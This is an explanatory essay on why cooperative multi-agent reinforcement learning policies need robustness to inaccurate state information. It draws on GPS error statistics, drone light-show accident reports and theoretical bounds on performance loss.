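# Why Multi-Agent Policies Need Robustness to Inaccurate State Information in Real-World Systems

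## What does a team of learning agents know about its surroundings, and how can that be wrong?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. An agent is a program that makes decisions, such as how to steer a car, fly a drone or switch the traffic lights at one junction. Most of the learning happens in simulators because trial and error with physical machines is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Simulators usually supply exact information about the surroundings, but sensors and radio links don't, so some researchers argue that a team needs policies that still work when its information is wrong.

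### Learning from a shared reward

Take a single agent first. At each time step it receives some information, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. The rule that turns information into actions is the agent's policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ to the power of t. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a default of 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The expected discounted total from some starting point, under a given policy, is that policy's value there:

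V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

In a cooperative team, every agent receives the same reward, which depends on what all of them do. If three robots are carrying a table and one lets go, all three get a low reward.

The state is the full set of facts about the world at one moment that determine what can happen next. An observation is what one agent receives about the state through its sensors and messages. State information is whatever an agent takes to be the state when it acts. For two drones flying side by side, the state includes both true positions and the wind. The first drone's observation might be a satellite fix and a radio message from the second. Its state information might then be an estimate that the second drone is ten metres to its left, which may not match the drones' true positions.

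The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In words: the world is in some state, each agent gets its own partial view, all agents act at once, the team collects one reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the actions. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the model as a tuple, which in slightly simplified lettering is ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

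- I is the set of agents, and S the set of states, with probabilities for the starting state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the joint action a leads from state s to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for the whole team.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O(o | a, s′) is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation o when a has led to s′.
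- H is the number of steps and γ the discount factor; most work needs only one of the two.

The function O is the only link between the world and what the agents know about it, and in a Dec-POMDP it is fixed.

In a toy problem called Dec-Tiger, a tiger sits behind one of two doors. Each agent can open a door or listen, which gives a noisy hint about the tiger's side. One growl from the left is weak evidence and several in a row are stronger, so a good policy has to use the history of observations, not only the latest. That leaves an enormous number of policies to search. With two possible observations and ten steps, an agent can face 1,023 histories, and with three actions available at each, it has 3 to the power of 1,023 deterministic policies.

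### Training with more information than the agents will have

To make the search easier, researchers let the learning algorithm use every agent's observations during training, and often the true state as well. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. This arrangement, called centralised training, decentralised execution, is the most common in the field, although Amato notes that nobody seems to have defined it formally.

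Exact information during training can also cause harm. Many methods train a second network, the critic, whose value estimates guide changes to the policy. If the critic for Dec-Tiger receives only the true state, it can produce only two values, one for "tiger left" and one for "tiger right". Listening doesn't move the tiger, so it doesn't improve the critic's estimate, and the agents learn to guess at a door instead of listening. Amato's remedy is to give the critic the agents' histories along with the state.

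Four algorithms of this family come up again and again in experiments on wrong information:

- QMIX learns a score for every action of every agent and combines the scores so that a rise in one agent's score never lowers the team's. Each agent can then simply take its own highest-scoring action.
- MADDPG trains policies for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, with a centralised critic. It has largely dropped out of general use, but Li and colleagues still include it in their robustness tests.
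- MAPPO, the most widely used method with a centralised critic, limits how far a single update can move a policy.
- HAPPO updates the agents one after another, so that each update takes account of the changes to the agents before it.

### Why simulators supply exact numbers

A simulator has to track every true position to compute the next moment. Passing those positions to the agents takes no extra work, while a programmer has to build a realistic simulated sensor.

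In *Simple Spread*, the Farama Foundation's current version of a common small test called particle-world navigation, three agents on a plane must cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. Each agent receives 18 numbers, which give its own velocity and position, the relative positions of the landmarks and its teammates, and any messages. By default, each agent can see every landmark and teammate. The source code computes each relative position by subtracting one true position from another, and adds no noise.

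*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) assigns a separate agent to each soldier on a team fighting the game's built-in opponent. Each agent sees only what lies within a radius of nine units, but it gets the exact distance, health and type of every soldier in that range.

Robotics simulators have more elaborate sensors than either game, but those sensors are still idealized. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), the simulators often leave out delays, the slow drift of motion sensors, and the satellite positioning errors caused by signals bouncing off buildings. Simulated communication is also nearly perfect.

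### Six kinds of error

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) lists measurement errors, noise, missing information, communication problems and malicious attacks as reasons an agent may lack accurate information. These causes are worth separating because a fix for one can be useless against another.

Random noise is the mildest kind of error. A depth camera pointed at a wall four metres away might return 3.97, then 4.05, then 4.01. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 readings shrinks the typical error to a tenth. Averaging helps much less when one bad reading tends to follow another, as often happens with real noise. Aljalbout and colleagues describe real noise as correlated over time and dependent on distance, motion, temperature and surface, whereas many simulators draw it from a bell curve of fixed width.

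Averaging sensor readings does not remove a constant bias. *Physical AI* (2026) lists camera calibration and proprioceptive bias, an error in a robot's measurements of its own joints, among the differences between simulated and real observations. If a shoulder sensor reads two degrees too high, the mean of a hundred readings is also two degrees too high, and the hand at the end of a one-metre arm is about 3.5 centimetres from where the robot calculates it to be.

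Information that was once correct can also be wrong by the time it arrives. If a drone flies at ten metres per second and its position reaches a teammate after 0.2 seconds, the position the teammate receives is off by two metres. *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (2025) treats delay as a separate problem for teams and trains a component to reconstruct the observation as it would have been without the delay. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that delayed observations and delayed actions lead to identical optimal solutions in a Dec-POMDP, although learning differed considerably between the two in its experiments.

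Readings can also be missing. Depth cameras drop out on shiny or transparent surfaces, and radio links lose packets. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so the gap must be filled with some number. When a user restricts what agents can see, *Simple Spread* fills the spare slots with zeros. But a relative position of zero is also the correct entry for a teammate at the agent's exact location. A policy trained with these zeros can learn that they mark missing data, but one trained without them may swerve to avoid a teammate that isn't there.

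A wrong reference frame can corrupt every position at once. On December 21, 2024, drones in a 500-drone light show over Lake Eola in Orlando collided and fell. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, records that one of them seriously injured a child. According to Orlando Weekly, the operator reported that the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees, and DroneXL (2025) adds that a file of launch parameters had not reached several of the drones. The case only illustrates this type of error, because the drones followed planned paths rather than learned policies and the investigators blamed a combination of errors. The geometry applies generally, though. A 7-degree rotation moves a drone 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres. The distances between drones stay the same if they all share the rotation, but their paths can cross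 if only some do.

The last kind of error is deliberate tampering, which differs from the other five because somebody chooses the error for the harm it does. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which a team has to cover a set of landmarks. With true information, the agents head for different landmarks. When an adversary alters the information each agent receives, they go the wrong way and leave one landmark uncovered.

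### Seeing too little and seeing wrongly

A soldier in the StarCraft test sees only part of the state, but nothing it receives is false. It can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one, and its policy has learned under that limitation. He and colleagues give an example in which the information is false. An agent plans the shortest safe path around an obstacle, but its sensors place the obstacle slightly to one side of its true position. The agent chooses a straight line that just clears the obstacle it perceives, and runs into the real one. Researchers call the difference between the true information and what the agent receives a state perturbation. The perturbation doesn't change the world itself, so what happens next still depends on where the obstacle really is.

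The two cases overlap, because a Dec-POMDP can include false observations. Growls in Dec-Tiger sometimes come from the wrong side, and a policy can allow for that if it has learned how often it happens. Suppose that the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, that each growl independently comes from the correct side 85% of the time, and that the policy was trained at that accuracy. After two growls from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is about 97%, so opening the right-hand door is reasonable. If the same policy is then used in a building where growls are correct only 60% of the time, that probability is only 69% after the same two growls, but the policy still opens the door.

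Inaccurate state information causes trouble mainly when the observation process in use differs from the one in training. Aljalbout and colleagues call this mismatch a perception gap and define it as the average divergence between the simulated and real observation functions over the states a robot meets. A policy trained on exact numbers is the extreme case, because nothing in its training taught it to allow for error.

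Han and colleagues prove that if perturbations follow a fixed rule, however severe, the problem is still an ordinary Dec-POMDP with an unusual observation function. It is no longer a Dec-POMDP when an adversary changes the perturbations in response to the team's policy, so some researchers use game models that include the adversary as a player.

### The argument in steps

In the common MARL tests, agents receive exact information, though not always the full state. Han et al. write that all MARL methods assume true state values during training, which is too sweeping if taken literally, since the StarCraft agents never act on the full state. He et al. note that a policy that is not robust to wrong state information can behave unsafely or even catastrophically.

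Robustness here means how well the team performs while its information is wrong. Li and colleagues separate it from resilience, which is how well the team recovers once a disturbance has ended. A power grid that holds its voltage despite noisy sensors is robust, and one that comes back quickly after a blackout is resilient. The argument concerns robustness, and it needs quite a few premises:

1. In deployed systems, agents often act on state information that is wrong by enough to matter.
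2. Because teammates depend on one another, wrong information in one agent can harm the whole team.
3. Teams trained on exact information lose a good deal of their performance when the information is wrong.
4. Better sensors, filtering and communication cannot remove enough of the error before it reaches the policy.
5. Designers can describe the remaining errors well enough in advance to train for them.
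6. Training against those errors makes teams more robust, at an acceptable cost in computation and in clean performance, meaning the team's score when its information is exact.
7. The gain carries over from the simulator to physical systems.

Designers of cooperative teams meant for the real world should train the teams' policies to be robust to inaccurate state information.

The first four premises support only the need for robustness. An engineer could accept all of them and still reject robust training, for instance because it reduces performance too much when the state information is accurate. If the fourth premise is false, an ordinary policy with a good filter on its inputs would be enough.

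## How inaccurate is state information in deployed systems?

The first premise is that agents in deployed systems often act on state information that is wrong by enough to matter. How much error matters depends on the task. An error of two metres hardly matters to a lone drone photographing a field, but it is larger than the gap between neighbouring drones in a light show. Any error figure, whether in metres, volts or seconds, therefore needs to be compared with the margin that the team has to keep.

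### Satellite positions

Outdoor drones, cars and robots get their positions largely from satellites, such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS). A receiver times the signals from several satellites, works out its distance from each, and computes its position from those distances. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks the results every second at fixed stations whose exact locations it knows. The FAA's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2025) covers July to September 2025, with about 7.9 million readings from most stations. These five stations include the best and the worst by the 95% figure:

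| Station | 95% of horizontal errors are below | 99.99% are below | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | 1.64 m | 6.17 m | 3.8 |
| Seattle | 1.70 m | 4.13 m | 2.4 |
| Albuquerque | 2.88 m | 5.22 m | 1.8 |
| San Juan | 4.07 m | 15.83 m | 3.9 |
| Honolulu | 7.93 m | 17.77 m | 2.2 |

Even when GPS is working normally, its official standard allows a 95% error of 8 metres on average around the globe and 15 metres at the worst site. A drone flying between buildings will usually have larger errors than a fixed station because it also picks up reflected signals.

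At a 2023 light show in Melbourne, drones came as close as about 1.5 metres to each other, according to *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), a report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB. The drones had no collision-avoidance sensors and relied entirely on being in the right place at the right time. Each drone was 36 centimetres square, so if the 1.5 metres is measured between their centres, two drones side by side touch once their errors towards each other add up to about 1.1 metres. Even in Minneapolis, one GPS reading in twenty is off by more than 1.5 metres. The ATSB judged uncorrected satellite positions not accurate enough for such a fleet.

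Operators deal with this by placing a second receiver at a known point nearby to measure the error in the signals and transmit a correction. In good conditions the remaining error is a few centimetres, which is small compared with 1.5 metres. So for a fleet like this, the premise holds only when the fleet uses raw GPS, or when the correction fails or is set up improperly.

Cars can tolerate slightly larger position errors. A typical American motorway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so a car in the middle of its lane appears to be in the next one if its measured position is off sideways by more than 1.85 metres. Raw GPS is usually accurate enough to identify the correct lane in Minneapolis, but in Honolulu a 95th-percentile error, if it were entirely sideways, would place the car two lanes over.

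### The shape of the errors

The FAA's figures allow a simple check of whether GPS errors follow the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, that many simulators use. If the errors have no bias and spread equally in every horizontal direction with standard deviation σ, the probability of an error larger than r is

P(error > r) = exp(−r² / 2σ²)

Setting this to 5% gives r = 2.45σ, and setting it to 0.01% gives r = 4.29σ. The 99.99% error should then be 1.75 times the 95% error. If the errors all lie along one line, say north to south, the ratio rises to 1.99, the maximum for an unbiased Gaussian. But the ratio is above 1.99 at 18 of the 26 stations for which the FAA gives both figures. For errors in height, it is above 1.99 at all 26.

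Everyday errors are a misleading guide to rare ones. A Gaussian that matches the 95% error in Minneapolis predicts a 99.99% error of 2.9 metres, less than half the true value. This gap could come from mixing calm and disturbed days, each with roughly Gaussian errors but a different width. If so, a simulator could imitate the errors fairly well by changing the width of the noise between training runs.

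The errors in the distances to individual satellites have even longer tails. For satellite 8, the standard deviation was 1.45 metres and the largest error was 29.2 metres, or 20 standard deviations. The largest of ten million independent Gaussian errors with the same standard deviation would usually be about 8 metres.

He and colleagues suggest that an agent should plan a path that clears every position an obstacle might occupy, given the reading. With raw GPS in Minneapolis, the true position is within 1.64 metres of the reading 95% of the time and within 6.17 metres 99.99% of the time. A robot that stays 6.17 metres from everything may have no path through a crowded yard.

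GPS errors are also biased. Over the three months, the error in the distance to satellite 19 averaged 0.95 metres, and the error for satellite 7 averaged −0.58 metres. Pure noise would have averaged much closer to zero over ten million readings.

They change slowly too. Under the official standard, the satellites' own contribution to the distance error should change by no more than 6 millimetres per second, 95% of the time, and the FAA reports that GPS met its standards for these errors. At 6 millimetres per second, an error takes nearly three minutes to change by a metre. A drone that takes 100 readings in ten seconds therefore gets almost the same satellite error 100 times. If any two of n readings have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

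σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Averaging 100 readings cuts the error by only 5% if the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.9, compared with 90% if the errors are independent. The 6-millimetre limit excludes errors from the upper atmosphere and the receiver, some of which vary faster.

Data also go missing in long blocks. GPS had seven satellite outages in the quarter, totaling 187 hours, and one of them lasted 152 hours. This did little harm because receivers still had enough other satellites to compute a position. But a simulator that drops each reading independently with a small probability would almost never produce a gap that long.

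### Errors that a whole team shares

Two drones flying side by side use mostly the same satellites, so errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits affect both drones almost equally. Write each drone's error as a shared part b plus a private part, n₁ or n₂. The error in their relative position is then

(b + n₁) − (b + n₂) = n₁ − n₂

and the shared part drops out. If each drone's error along some direction has standard deviation σ, and the two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). For σ = 1.5 metres, this comes to 2.1 metres when the errors are independent but only 0.2 metres when ρ is 0.99.

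A simulator that gives each agent independent noise can therefore make it look too hard for the drones to keep their spacing and too easy to keep the formation in the right place. Independent errors largely cancel when the drones average their estimates, but a shared error remains, so the whole formation can drift towards a crowd while every drone stays at the right distance from its neighbours.

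Solar storms are an extreme case because they disturb the upper atmosphere over whole regions at once. According to the FAA's January 2025 report, strong storms affected GPS during the quarter it covers, although every station met the standard even on the worst days. The typical distance error for the worst satellite that quarter was 4.05 metres, compared with 2.12 metres in the summer quarter of 2025.

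### What went wrong at four drone shows

Light shows are useful evidence because hundreds of drones fly within a few metres of each other and officials investigate the serious accidents. None of the four fleets used learned policies, so we can learn from the accidents which errors occur in real fleets, but not how a learned policy would have responded to them.

The official cause of the Orlando accident of December 2024 was a misplaced show centre, according to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local radio station's account of the final report. The pilot placed the centre about 5 metres from the spot where the drones were standing, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed paths during take-off and collided. A separate 7-degree error in the heading moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The NTSB's preliminary report had also pointed to the missing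 launch file.

The error in Orlando was in the reference data used to interpret the drones' positions, so better satellite receivers would not have helped. It stayed constant for the whole flight and affected the 498 of 500 drones that received the new value when the crew adjusted the centre. The crew also removed two drones before take-off after a reboot failed to fix them, but it is unclear whether these were the two that missed the update. According to WDBO, the operator had no formal procedure for a second person to check critical settings before launch. Such a check would have been much easier to add than a robust policy.

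The failure in Sydney on May 25, 2026 looks more like a sensing problem. Many drones in a fleet of about a thousand suddenly left the formation (*A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, 2026). The operator, Skymagic, said that a number of drones began emergency landings "in response to compromised positional accuracy" (Nelson, 2026, *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*). The company blamed a change in radio conditions after take-off and, as DroneXL (2026) reports, stressed that nobody had caused it deliberately. If that is right, a test flight an hour earlier might have found nothing wrong.

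Skymagic's explanation is plausible, but the company has a stake in the answer. The ATSB lists its investigation as active, with a report due in the last quarter of 2026. Ideally, the report will explain why 89 drones came down and about 900 didn't. A disturbance affecting the whole fleet can still affect individual drones very differently, for example because some are closer to the source or have fewer satellites in view. Modeling the errors as identical across drones, or as independent, would describe such a disturbance poorly.

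In March 2025, only one of 540 drones in Durham, in the north of England, had corrupted estimates of its position and height. According to AAIB (2025), the UK's air accident investigator, the cause was vertical vibration, possibly from a worn motor. The estimates indicated that the drone was descending, so its controller added thrust, and it climbed out of the formation to 196 metres. Its motors then cut out automatically, and it landed in a hedge 50 metres outside the area the operator had kept clear.

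That error was confined to one drone, but it stayed in one direction long enough to carry the drone far above the others, unlike small random noise. A teammate relying on that drone's reported height would have received values that were always wrong in the same direction.

The Melbourne accident was the largest of the four, with 427 of 500 drones lost in the harbour. The ATSB found that the cause was wind at more than twice the drones' published limit of 15.6 knots. The wind pushed the drones off their paths, which is a different problem from inaccurate position data, so the accident is weaker evidence for the premise than its size suggests.

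In Melbourne, the inaccurate state information was the pilot's belief about the wind speed. The crew's last reading before launch was 14 knots, just under the limit, but they had taken it at ground level and the drones were to fly far higher. During the flight, the control computer displayed the wind speed the drones were meeting, but the pilot didn't know about that display and the software had no alarm. Teams of learning agents can fail in the same way if a useful reading exists somewhere in the system but isn't an input to the policy.

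The Melbourne accident also left a rare timed record of a communication failure, in which the control computer lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds. Many of them were heading into the water, so the accident itself caused some of the lost links. But in a model where each radio link fails independently, 400 out of 500 links would almost never fail within 20 seconds, and a team that depends on messages needs them most during an accident like this.

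### Positions that cars send each other

Cars that exchange their positions by radio have two sources of error, the position itself and its age on arrival. Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, work with cars at a tenth of normal size that share what their sensors detect. A safety filter checks each action that the policy picks. For a car following another one, it tries to keep this quantity from falling below zero:

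h = x_tar − x_ego − c·v_ego − Δ

Here x_tar and x_ego are the positions of the car ahead and the car behind, v_ego is the speed of the car behind, c is a time gap and Δ is a fixed extra distance. If the reported position of the car ahead is too far forward, the computed h is too large by the same amount. Suppose that full-sized cars travel at 30 metres per second with c = 1 second and Δ = 5 metres. The filter then requires a gap of 35 metres. A position error of 3 metres leaves a true gap of 32 metres. An error of 8 metres, about the 95% level for raw GPS in Honolulu, removes all of Δ and 3 metres of the distance meant for reacting.

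The effect of delay depends on where the other car is. At 30 metres per second, a position that is 0.1 seconds old is 3 metres out of date. For the car ahead, the old position is behind the true one, so the gap looks smaller than it is and the follower leaves extra room. A car coming up from behind in the next lane looks further away than it is, so a lane change looks safer than it is. Noise that is equally likely to shift a position forward or backward can't reproduce this consistent backward shift. Smith and colleagues train the agents with old states from a stored history, so the errors have the right direction.

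### Traffic detectors and grid meters

In some systems, errors too small to notice in any single reading add up. Many traffic lights count cars with loops of wire under the road surface. To estimate a queue, a controller can subtract the cars that have left a stretch of road from those that have entered. If 900 cars enter per hour and the entrance loop misses 2% of them while the exit loop counts perfectly, the estimate is 18 cars too low after an hour. At 7 metres per stopped car, the estimated queue is 126 metres too short.

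If both loops missed 2% of cars at random, the errors would partly cancel, and the estimate would typically be off by about 6 cars. The bias therefore produces an error roughly three times as large as random misses at the same rate would, unless the controller resets its count whenever the queue clears. The error also affects neighbouring junctions if their agents use the estimate to decide how many cars to send.

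The case looks weaker for voltage control in power grids, where devices such as solar inverters adjust their output to keep the voltage within limits. American utilities normally aim to supply homes at between 114 and 126 volts. A meter that reads 1% low is off by about 1.2 volts, a tenth of that range. This error is harmless at 120 volts but matters near the upper limit, where a true 126.5 volts reads as 125.2 and the inverter does not correct it. A designer who knows the size of the error can allow for it by aiming for a slightly narrower range.

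Someone who tampers with the readings can cause errors larger than 1%. They could, for example, report 120 volts at every home on a street while the true voltage climbs past the limit.

### How often is "often"?

The error rates for the loops and meters are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the problem. The FAA's figures are real measurements, but they come from stationary outdoor receivers, each measured separately. For warehouse robots or cars on city streets, designers need data comparing several moving agents' position estimates with a trusted reference at the same moments. Without these data, they have to guess how strongly the agents' errors are correlated, and as the drone example showed, that guess can change the estimated spacing error tenfold.

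Accident reports cover only the shows that went wrong, so we can't tell from four accidents how many flights had similar errors and landed safely. Errors larger than a team's margin do occur in real fleets, even those whose positioning is normally excellent, and the premise holds in that sense. The claim that state information is often inaccurate has much better support for raw satellite positions than for the corrected positions, working meters and checked settings that a careful operator would use.

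## Why can one agent's wrong information harm the whole team?

Wrong information in one agent does extra damage when the agents' jobs depend on each other. Their actions may have to fit together, or one agent's mistake may put the others in a situation they never met in training. For example, if five robots carry a table and one misjudges where the doorway is, the team may break the table and fail the whole task. A team of five drones photographing separate fields would lose at most a fifth of its pictures if one drone had a bad position fix. A shared reward can't explain this difference, because both teams have one.

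A shared reward makes the harm worse while the team is still learning. If one robot drops its corner of the table because of a bad reading, the low reward may also make the other four less likely to repeat their correct actions.

### Two robots and two points

Suppose that two robots have to cover two points, one on the left and one on the right. Whichever robot is further left takes the left point. The robots don't exchange messages, so each works out the order for itself. The true gap between them is 1 metre, and each robot estimates it with an independent Gaussian error that has no bias and a standard deviation of σ. A robot gets the order wrong if its error exceeds 1 metre in the wrong direction, which happens with probability

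p = Φ(−1/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x.

If exactly one robot gets the order wrong, both drive to the same point and leave the other point uncovered. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If both get it wrong, they swap points, so both points are covered but the robots drive further than necessary.

Suppose an uncovered point carries a penalty of 1 and a needless swap a penalty of 0.2. If each robot errs independently with probability p, the rule's average penalty is 2p(1 − p) + 0.2p². If the robots always make the same error, they never leave a point uncovered, and the average penalty is only 0.2p.

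| σ | One robot is wrong | Clash, independent errors | Cost, independent errors | Cost, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2.3% | 4.4% | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 1 m | 15.9% | 26.7% | 0.272 | 0.032 |
| 2 m | 30.9% | 42.7% | 0.446 | 0.062 |

In this example, disagreement harms the team far more than error does. The errors have to be nearly identical before clashes become rare. At σ = 1 metre, a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors only lowers the clash rate from 26.7% to 19.2%, and a correlation of 0.9 still leaves it at 8.6%.

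The designer could also ignore the robots' positions and always send the first robot to the left point. If that robot starts on the left half the time, this fixed assignment causes a needless swap half the time and costs 0.1 on average, whatever σ is. If the errors are independent, it does better than the rule based on state information once σ exceeds about 0.62 metres. If the errors are identical, the rule always does better, because p stays below one half.

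One way to divide up tasks without a central controller is to run the same assignment program on every drone, so that each drone computes the whole plan and carries out its own part. Alighanbari and How (2005) point out in *Decentralized Task Assignment for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that this approach depends heavily on all the drones having the same information about the situation. When robots' information differs, they may claim the same task, duplicate work or take inefficient routes, according to *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026).

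The waste can be larger when a task needs several robots. *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026) covers robots that send no messages and choose tasks based on what their own sensors detect about nearby robots. A task counts as done only when the required number of robots are close to it. If a task needs three robots and one goes elsewhere by mistake, the other two have travelled there for nothing.

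### Larger teams make more mistakes

If each of N agents independently misjudges with probability p, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 2.3%, as for σ = 0.5 metres, this is 4.5% for two agents, 21% for ten, 68% for fifty and 90% for a hundred. (For two agents it is slightly higher than the clash rate because it includes the case where both are wrong.)

The harm from one agent's wrong information depends on the task. If a hundred robots do separate jobs and two or three make a mistake on average, the team loses two or three per cent of its work. But if they are all holding up the same roof, one mistake may bring it down.

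Better sensors can offset the growth, and with Gaussian errors they wouldn't have to be much better. To keep the probability of any mistake at 5%, p has to be about 2.5% in a team of two and 0.05% in a team of a hundred. In the two-robot geometry, that means reducing σ from 0.51 to 0.30 metres. Such a small improvement is enough only because large errors are rare in a Gaussian distribution. At some stations, the FAA's satellite data showed rare errors more than twice as large as a Gaussian would predict, so a real team of a hundred might need a much bigger improvement.

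### A limit on the damage

Most tasks don't have numbers as convenient as those in the two-robot example. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves a general limit on the loss for a single agent. In its model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, an adversary picks each state perturbation from an allowed set.

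The limit depends on how much the agent's behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues measure this by the total variation distance D, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. If a policy brakes 90% of the time on the true reading and 70% of the time on the false one, and otherwise drives on, D is 0.2. Let V be the policy's value with true information, Ṽ its value under the worst adversary, and R_max the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. The theorem is then

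V − Ṽ ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

with D taken at the state and perturbation where it is largest.

The printed constant is slightly too small. The proof relies on an inequality with two terms from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), and it omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the first. Restoring that factor gives

2[1/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max = 2R_max/(1 − γ)²

A small example shows that the correction is necessary. An agent earns 1 per step on a road. If it leaves the road, it loses 1 in that step and every later one, because it can't get out of the ditch. Its policy always stays on the road when it perceives the road. When it perceives the ditch, it picks "leave" 10% of the time, which is harmless in the real ditch, where its actions have no effect. Suppose an adversary makes the road look like the ditch, so D = 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the agent's value falls from 2 to 1.27. This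 loss of 0.73 exceeds the maximum of 0.6 given by the printed constant but is within the corrected maximum of 0.8.

At γ = 0.99 the two constants differ by only 1%, so the error has little practical effect. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) still uses the printed constant.

More seriously, the limit is informative only for tiny changes in behaviour. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the value lies between −100 and 100, so no loss can exceed 200. The corrected limit already reaches 200 at D = 0.01. This is only partly due to slack in the theorem. In the road example with γ = 0.99, a shift of 0.01 lowers the value by about 100, because the agent has many chances to leave the road and one exit ruins everything afterwards.

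A policy that does the same thing in every state has D = 0 and loses nothing when its information is wrong. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 with true information and 0 under an adversary, while choosing at random has a value of 50 in both cases. The fixed assignment of the two robots also gives up some performance with true information so that wrong information can't do any harm.

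### From one agent to N

To apply the limit to a team, treat the team as a single agent whose action is the joint action of all its members. If each member picks its action independently, given its own information, the joint shift is at most the sum of the members' shifts:

D_team ≤ D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N

The proof uses a second meaning of total variation distance. If we draw one action from an agent's behaviour with true information and another from its behaviour with false information, we can link the two draws in many ways, and D is the smallest probability with which they differ. We link each agent's two draws separately, so that they differ with probability exactly Dᵢ. The team's two joint actions differ only if at least one agent's pair differs, which has probability at most the sum of the Dᵢ. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018),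 a paper on a physics problem, contains a short proof of this kind.

Because the pairs are independent, the probability that at least one differs is 1 − (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)…(1 − D_N). If every shift equals p, this is the same 1 − (1 − p)^N as before. Combining the sum with the corrected constant gives a limit for the whole team:

V − Ṽ ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · (D₁ + … + D_N)

With γ = 0.99 and ten agents, this is informative only if the average shift per agent is below 0.1%.

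The sum can also overstate the joint shift. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves that the individual shifts determine the joint shift only to within a factor of roughly √N. For example, a hundred agents might each have a shift of 1%. If every agent always acts correctly on true information and errs 1% of the time on false information, the joint shift is 63%. If every agent instead chooses between two actions almost evenly, and false information lowers the probability of one action from 50.5% to 49.5%, the joint shift is at most 10%. Policies that always take their highest-scoring action, as QMIX's do after training, are closer to the first case. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that is accurate up to a constant factor in every case, but it requires each agent's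 full action probabilities.

Even an exact joint shift would miss much of what goes wrong in the two-robot example, because total variation distance measures how often the team's actions change, but not whether the new actions fit together. At σ = 1 metre, the joint shift is 16% if the robots make identical errors and 29% if their errors are independent. The limit on the loss therefore less than doubles, while the actual loss rises more than eightfold, from 0.032 to 0.272.

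### Doubts about what a teammate knows

An agent may not act on correct information if it can't be sure its teammate has it too. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that such doubts can prevent two players from coordinating even after they have exchanged many messages confirming the information.

Two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. In the usual situation, both do best by playing safe. In the other, which arises less than half the time, each gains 1 if both take the risk. A player who takes the risk alone loses 2, and a player who plays safe gets nothing. Rubinstein's result only requires that the loss exceed the gain. Only the first player learns which situation they are in.

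In the rare situation, the first player's computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, which confirms it. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

On average, the computers send about 100 messages before one gets lost. By then both players know that the situation is the rare one, both know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. But if the first player plays safe in the usual situation, the only equilibrium is for both players to play safe every time, however many messages they have exchanged. The reasoning starts from the player who has heard nothing:

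1. If the second player has received no message, the usual situation is far more likely than a lost message, so the second player plays safe.
2. Suppose that the first player has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost (probability 1%) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99%). The first case is slightly more likely, and in that case the second player plays safe. Taking the risk would lose about 0.5 on average even if the second player took it in the other case, so the first player plays safe too.
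3. A second player who has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back faces the same odds, and so does every player further along the chain.

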